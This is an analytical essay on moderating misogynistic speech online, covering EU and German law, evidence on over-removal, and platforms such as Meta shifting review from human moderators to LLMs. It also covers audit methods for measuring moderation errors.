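The Trump administration regards some foreign rules on online speech as censorship. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced visa bans on foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans". He argued that foreign officials had acted against American companies and residents without authority (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*). In December 2025 the State Department barred, among others, the two leaders of HateAid, the organisation that supported Renate Künast's case, and the head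 of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

In July 2026 federal judge James Boasberg blocked the policy on researchers, finding that it threatened non-citizens simply for working in content moderation and probably violated the First Amendment. Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026) adds that only governments, or people acting for them, can censor, because a private platform that removes posts is choosing what to carry.

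That argument is a good defence of moderators and researchers, but it doesn't settle the complaint about the DSA, because the EU is a government and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Austrian case is the strongest example for the American objection, since it shows that a European court may order the removal of an insult everywhere, including in countries where it is lawful. However, the DSA does not define illegal speech, and many of its procedures help people get posts back. The Commission counts almost 50 million reversals in two years, 30% of the decisions that users appealed. It is unclear how far platforms write strict global rules to satisfy European regulators. If they often do, the law indirectly caused some of the 99% of decisions that rest on platforms' own terms.

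### Do deadlines and fines cause over-removal?

In theory, legal duties should affect how many posts a platform removes. Under the threshold rule given earlier, a platform that gives a wrongful removal a weight of 4 and a miss a weight of 1 removes posts that score above 0.8. If the risk of a fine raises the weight of a miss to 4, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the platform removes many more doubtful posts. A right of appeal raises the threshold by giving wrongful removals more weight. A short deadline leaves less time for human review. France's Constitutional Council relied on similar reasoning in 2020 when it struck down a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech.

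The main test is Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which applied in full from January 2018 until the DSA largely replaced it in 2024. It required large platforms to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful posts generally within seven days. Platforms risked fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures.

Platforms' first reports show that in the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 21% of the posts that people reported under the law, YouTube 27% and Twitter 11%. These rates do not suggest that platforms were removing posts in panic, but they are incomplete. Platforms checked reported posts against their own rules first. Facebook's form for legal complaints was hard to find, and the authorities fined the company €2 million in 2019 for reporting too few complaints. Most importantly, nobody outside the platforms could check whether the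 removed posts had been lawful.

Later studies compared speech before and after the law. The economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that posts became less hateful, and that anti-refugee crimes fell more in places where more people used far-right social media. Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko found a drop in hateful tweeting about migration in Germany relative to Austria. These results are good evidence that the law had an effect, but they don't measure over-removal, because hate would also have fallen if platforms had deleted offensive but lawful posts.

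A 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that opposes hate speech bans, collected comments on large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Legal experts assessed a sample of those that later disappeared and found that between 87.5% and 99.7% were lawful, with the highest share in Germany. The result does not show that Germany's law caused the deletions. Platforms ban much lawful speech, the people who run a page can delete comments for any reason, and the share was also about 95% in Sweden, which had no similar law.

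Newer European figures also suggest that platforms don't delete everything people report. Facebook users in the EU sent 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content in the first half of 2025. Meta acted on about 19% of them and says that people reviewed every notice. In a monitoring exercise under the EU's voluntary code on illegal hate speech, platforms removed 60.6% of what specialist organisations reported, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct*. Platforms disputed a significant share of the reports or classed them as mistaken.

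To answer the question, researchers would need a random sample of posts removed before and after a law came into force, or in similar countries with and without one. Lawyers would then judge the posts without knowing which group each came from. Only the platforms hold the removed posts. The DSA's database records when and why a platform acted, but not the text of the post, so an outsider who finds the entry for the woman's post can't tell that she was quoting someone else.

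## Which decisions should software take without a person?

The case for letting software act alone is strongest for explicit threats, because delay does harm and the wording leaves little doubt. Reclaimed slurs, quoted abuse and criticism of politicians need a person's judgement before removal. Human review helps only if the reviewer has time to read the context and does more than confirm the software's label. Platforms have often not given reviewers that time, and the largest platforms are now replacing many reviewers with LLMs.

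### What Meta is handing to software

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Those contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta suggested that software was better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

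Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says people will still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, decide when to inform the police, and make the final decision when someone appeals against the loss of an account. Meta makes no such promise about appeals over a single post, although EU law requires human involvement in those too.

By June 2026, Meta had replaced people with LLMs for about half of review requests, and it aimed to automate at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) takes these figures from the Financial Times. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026) draws on the same investigation and adds that the LLMs learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Some employees complained that the rollout was too fast,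 that the models blocked harmless content and that Meta lacked good measures of their performance, but Meta rejects the criticism.

The best argument for the plan is that an LLM review costs far less than a human one. Under the threshold rule described earlier, a platform sends a post for review only when the review is worth its cost, so cheaper reviews would let it check many doubtful posts that it now removes or leaves up automatically.

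Meta has published good results for automated moderation of other content, but no comparable result for hateful conduct. In early tests, its new systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. Meta credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. These results are weak evidence about how well software detects misogyny, because an insult's meaning often depends on who wrote it.

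Meta also told the Financial Times that its models make 13% fewer errors than reviewers and find 10% more violations. Like Meta's overall precision figure, these averages could include worse results for hateful conduct, so they don't show whether the change helps or harms women who write about abuse.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. This seems to conflict with Meta's promise that people make the final decision on disabled accounts, unless users were giving up before they reached a person.

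### TikTok, YouTube and X

TikTok is the most open about relying on software, as its entries in the EU database show. In August 2025 it put hundreds of moderation jobs in London at risk and said automation already accounted for more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules.

YouTube's software finds most of the videos that the company removes. Some go to human reviewers. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that YouTube had told reviewers to leave up videos in the public interest, including videos about gender, if no more than half of the content broke the rules. The earlier limit was a quarter.

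X often limits a post's reach instead of removing it, and since April 2023 it has labelled some of the posts it restricts for hateful conduct. It is unclear how many of its decisions are made by people, because its entries in the EU database are hard to reconcile with the speed it reports.

All of these companies have cut staff who could check the software. Just Security's *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do* (2026) describes rolling layoffs of thousands of safety workers across the major platforms in recent years.

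### What the parties want

Meta holds that software should take a decision once it does so more accurately than the current system. The company tests each model against its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only if it consistently does better than existing methods. This rule is sensible if the tests are sound and cover the decision in question. But Meta measures accuracy by the reviewers' answers, so a model could pass by repeating their mistakes.

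The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed lasting automation in 2020, when platforms sent moderators home during the pandemic, but it now accepts that automation will stay. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) write that one benefit of software is that it can spare moderators from disturbing material, though the people who train the models face a similar burden. In the second part of the series, EFF recommends that software help moderators rather than replace them, for instance by choosing which posts they see first. It also wants regular audits for bias, and appeals in which users can explain the context and a person decides. It opposes laws that would force platforms to automate.

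The Oversight Board takes a position between the two. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that LLMs could reduce wrongful removals and give users better explanations. They also warn that the models still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which misogynistic posts often use. They ask Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight whether people or software make the decisions, but the Board did not ask for a person in every case.

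In October 2026 the Oversight Board began a wider study, which it announced with a call for comments in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to the new system. The Board asks how platforms should route posts to human reviewers, how appeals should work and how outsiders could test the models. It has not yet published its findings.

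Groups that support women under attack tend to stress speed. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, said in 2022 that more than half of the survivors it surveyed received no response when they reported abuse to a platform. In Germany, Renate Künast sued Facebook with HateAid's support over a meme that attributed an invented quotation to her. She wanted the company to find and delete other copies without her having to report each one. Courts in Frankfurt largely sided with her in 2022 and 2024.

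Künast's demand leaves the hard decision with people. A court has judged the meme, and software would then look for copies. But a copy can have a new caption that exposes the quotation as false, so a person still has to look at altered versions.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that wants stricter enforcement against antisemitism, made a related argument to the Board. It wrote that LLMs could handle volume and leave people more time for complex cases, but that platforms must design human oversight around the models' difficulty with context. Its examples include a juice-box emoji that stands for Jews because the words sound alike. Women's groups face the same problem with coded insults. CyberWell also objects to inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings, which human review could make worse if staff hesitate to act against famous users.

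Moderators' representatives object to the loss of jobs and skills, and to moderators' working conditions. The Communication Workers Union, which organises TikTok staff in London, argued in 2025 that the company was replacing its moderators with immature AI and making users less safe. An international alliance of moderators' unions has called for limits on exposure to traumatic material, an end to unrealistic quotas and lasting mental health care. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran design workshops with 33 practitioners from the industry and civil society. She reached a similar conclusion, attributing the failures of moderation partly to exploitative labour practices and chronic underinvestment in safety.

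Meta, EFF and CyberWell all want people to handle the hardest cases. Meta and EFF also want people to decide appeals over disabled accounts, and EFF wants the same for appeals over every removed post. EFF and the Board want regular audits, while Meta accepts continuous testing but does it itself. The main disagreement is over who decides which cases are hard. If the software decides, a post it misreads with high confidence never reaches a person.

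### How reliable are human reviewers?

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's review teams made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. Paul Barrett of New York University applied that rate to the three million items that reviewers handled each day and estimated 300,000 mistakes a day (*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, 2020). The rate covers every kind of violation, and misogyny is probably harder to judge than most.

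The Guardian reported in 2017 that Facebook moderators often had about ten seconds to make a decision. Barrett counted about 15,000 reviewers, each handling 200 items a day, which would leave up to 2.4 minutes per item in an eight-hour shift. Both figures could be right if short posts take seconds and long videos take much longer. Either is too little time to read a thread, look at the author's earlier posts and work out whether she is quoting someone.

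A second reviewer helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. If each review had an independent 10% chance of error, four reviews would all be wrong once in 10,000 cases. Yet all four reviews of the Swedish video about an abusive relationship were wrong, apparently because the reviewers misread the rule in the same way.

Reviewers may also defer to the software. The best evidence comes from medicine, where Kate Goddard and colleagues found in a 2012 review, *Automation bias*, that clinicians who received wrong advice from decision software were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those without the software. Moderators are under more time pressure than most clinicians, so the effect could be larger for them, but they may also distrust a tool they see fail every day.

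Human review can lose much of its benefit if the reviewer sometimes accepts the software's label without checking it. Suppose software flags 100 posts, 50 of which the rules permit. A careful reviewer who misjudges 10% of the permitted posts would wrongly remove 5. If she accepted the software's label half the time, she would wrongly remove 27 or 28. Of these, 25 would come down without real review, and she would misjudge the other 2 or 3 herself. A platform can reduce this deference by hiding the label until the reviewer has made a first decision, and can measure it by mixing in posts that it knows the software got wrong.

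Moderating content also harms the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. In 2024 a psychiatrist diagnosed the disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content in Kenya. They were claimants in a lawsuit, so we can't infer from them how common the disorder is among all moderators, but that many cases at one site is alarming. Requiring a person to read every rape threat before software acts would expose moderators to a great deal of harm and correct few mistakes.

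### Are LLMs better than reviewers at judging hate speech?

Published comparisons have had mixed results, and most tested old models. In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (2023), Huang, Kwak and An gave ChatGPT tweets that annotators had labelled as implicitly hateful. ChatGPT agreed with the label on 80% of them, and lay people's views on the disputed tweets were closer to ChatGPT's than to the original labels. Because every tweet had been labelled as implicitly hateful, the test doesn't measure how often ChatGPT would flag harmless ones.

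Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, in *Watch Your Language* (2024), gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities and asked whether particular comments broke them. The model's median accuracy was 64% and its median precision 83%, measured against what the moderators had removed. Some of the apparent errors may be the moderators' own, since volunteers miss many comments and do not always follow their written rules.

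People did better than AI models in a 2025 study of identifying videos that advertisers might not want to appear beside. Levi and colleagues, in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, reported an F1 of 0.98 for trained reviewers and 0.91 for the best models, which cost far less. The task differs from judging misogyny, and current models are stronger than those tested.

The result depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. A model could easily outperform Kirk and colleagues' crowdworkers, who labelled almost everything sexist, and still do worse than their trained annotators. Reviewers who have ten seconds per post may perform more like the crowdworkers, so Meta could be right that its LLMs outperform its present workforce, even if they would do worse than a well-trained team with more time. There seems to be no public comparison of current LLMs with professional moderators on gender-based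 hate speech. Meta could produce one from data it already has.

### Four ways to divide the work

A platform can let software remove posts with no human involvement, or let it remove them and have a person decide appeals. It can use software only to rank posts and have a person make each decision. It can also restrict software to limiting a post's reach or adding a warning. The table shows the likely result for each example post.

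| Post | Removal by software alone | Removal, then human appeal | Software ranks, person decides | Reduced reach or a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rape threat | Stopped at once | Stopped at once | The councillor may read it first | Useful only if it hides the message from her |
| 2. "Proud sluts" | Wrongly removed | Restored late, if she appeals | Probably stays up | Fewer people see it that day |
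| 3. Quoted abuse | Wrongly removed | Restored if she can explain | Stays up if the reviewer reads all of it | Readers must click through |
| 4. "Too kind for politics" | Stays up | Stays up | Stays up | Probably unaffected |
| 5. "Incompetent liar" | Probably stays up | Probably stays up | Stays up | Criticism may quietly lose its audience |
| 6. "Men are trash" | Follows the written rule | Follows the written rule | Varies by reviewer | Author might reconsider after a prompt |

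The severity of a threat is a reason for software to act before a person has looked. The threat can do harm as soon as the councillor opens the message, so a review an hour later is too late. Software should hold the message back and keep a copy, since deleting it could destroy evidence. York and McSherry cite a similar concern from Human Rights Watch, which warned in 2020 that nobody knows how much evidence of serious crimes has been lost through removals. Once the message is held, a person can decide whether to inform the police, which is also Meta's stated practice. None of this is possible on an end-to-end encrypted service, where the platform cannot read a message unless the recipient reports it.

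Reversibility matters because restoring a post does not bring back the audience it missed while it was down. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, a protest movement, during a national day of action. According to Wallace, the account was down for about 90 minutes at the height of the events, and its administrators were locked out for several hours. The proud marcher's post has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the march is over by the time an appeal succeeds the next morning.

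A deadline for human review helps only if it is short enough for the event. During Brazil's presidential election that month, Meta promised human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. A two-hour deadline would not have helped No Kings, whose account was back sooner. The promise covered two presidential campaigns, and Meta could not offer it to billions of users at the same cost. A platform could still prioritize posts that are spreading quickly or concern an event under way.

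Ambiguity is a reason to use a human reviewer only if the reviewer can see the evidence that would settle the case. A reviewer who opens the marcher's profile and finds photographs of her with her friends can resolve the doubt. For the woman who copied out abuse, the missing evidence is her own explanation, so the platform should ask her before it removes the post. An LLM with a clear instruction about quotation might judge posts like hers better than a hurried reviewer, given how far such an instruction cut GPT-4's false positives.

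More human review would do little to settle whether "Men are trash" should be allowed, because the rule is ambiguous. Reviewers could reasonably disagree. If the platform first wrote down whether exaggerated anger at men is allowed, software would at least treat identical posts alike. People should make that decision in public, once for all such posts.

Limiting reach is a poor choice for political speech, though it looks mild. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court in October that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of his posts in a way that benefited his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors, and Bolsonaro's campaign later said that it had also been treated unfairly. Whoever was right, voters and candidates cannot tell error from bias when restrictions are made without notice. Software should therefore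 not demote a post that calls a minister a liar unless a person has found a violation.

Appeals to a person are necessary but not enough. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU complained about only 21% of removals for hateful conduct, so the rest never got a second review. A platform can address this by having people check a random sample of removals, whether or not users complained, and restoring any similar posts that the software wrongly removed.

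Deciding everything by hand also takes a lot of time. In the earlier example of a million comments, the low threshold flagged 58,000. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take 483 hours, or about 60 eight-hour shifts, and most of those comments broke no rule. The higher threshold flagged 5,495, which would take about 46 hours to read but miss half the abuse. A cheap LLM check before human review could cut the 58,000 considerably. But the LLM may discard subtle misogyny or keep the same wrongly flagged posts, so people also need to review a sample of what it rejected.

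The six posts therefore need different treatment. Software can withhold the threat without human review, and it should leave up the remarks about kind women and the lying minister. The posts by the marcher and the woman quoting abuse should stay up until a person has reviewed them, perhaps with a warning screen on the quoted abuse. The rule covering "Men are trash" needs to be clearer before people or software enforce it.

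### What an outside audit would need

Wallace cites an October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms have disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. To measure errors in detecting misogyny, the auditor would need access to the posts themselves, including removed posts and posts the software left up.

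Checking removals is fairly cheap. If about 90% of hateful conduct removals are correct, a random sample of 384 is enough to estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384

Separate estimates for reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse, or for each language, would each need a sample of that size.

Checking for misses takes much more work. If one post in 1,000 violates the rule, a random sample of 100,000 posts contains only about 100 violations. If the software caught 50 of them, the auditor would know that recall is between about 40% and 60%. An auditor can save labour by sampling more heavily from posts with middling scores and weighting the results, but must still include some posts with very low scores. "Women are too kind for politics" scored 0.14 in the earlier example, and an audit that sampled only posts scoring 0.2 or higher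 would never find posts like it.

People must also label the sample independently of the software. Meta said in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content. Suppose a sample contains ten misogynistic posts, four of them implicit, and the enforcement model misses those four. If a similar model labels the sample, it may miss the same four. The audit would then show six violations and perfect recall, when the software had caught only 60% of the misogynistic posts. Trained annotators should label at least part of the sample without seeing any model's answer, and the auditor should report how often the annotators disagreed.

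For each decision, the auditor also needs to know the wording of the policy, the instructions to the model, the model's score, the surrounding conversation, what the reviewer saw and which version of the model was used. heise reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, so results from testing the old model may not apply to the new one.

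An auditor can find some biases only by changing one detail of a post and running it through the software again. Park and colleagues swapped words for men and women, and an auditor could also swap politicians' names or turn a quotation into a direct insult. Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied with its rulings, including an order to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. Swapping the candidates' names in test posts would have provided direct evidence of how the tool treats each one, without requiring Meta to explain how the model works.

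Such access is risky because the sample would contain private messages, threats and the names of people under attack. Auditors could work on the platform's own secure systems and publish only totals and invented examples. The Oversight Board's confidential access to Meta's system may work similarly, but the public can judge the Board's conclusions only if Meta lets the Board publish the error rates.
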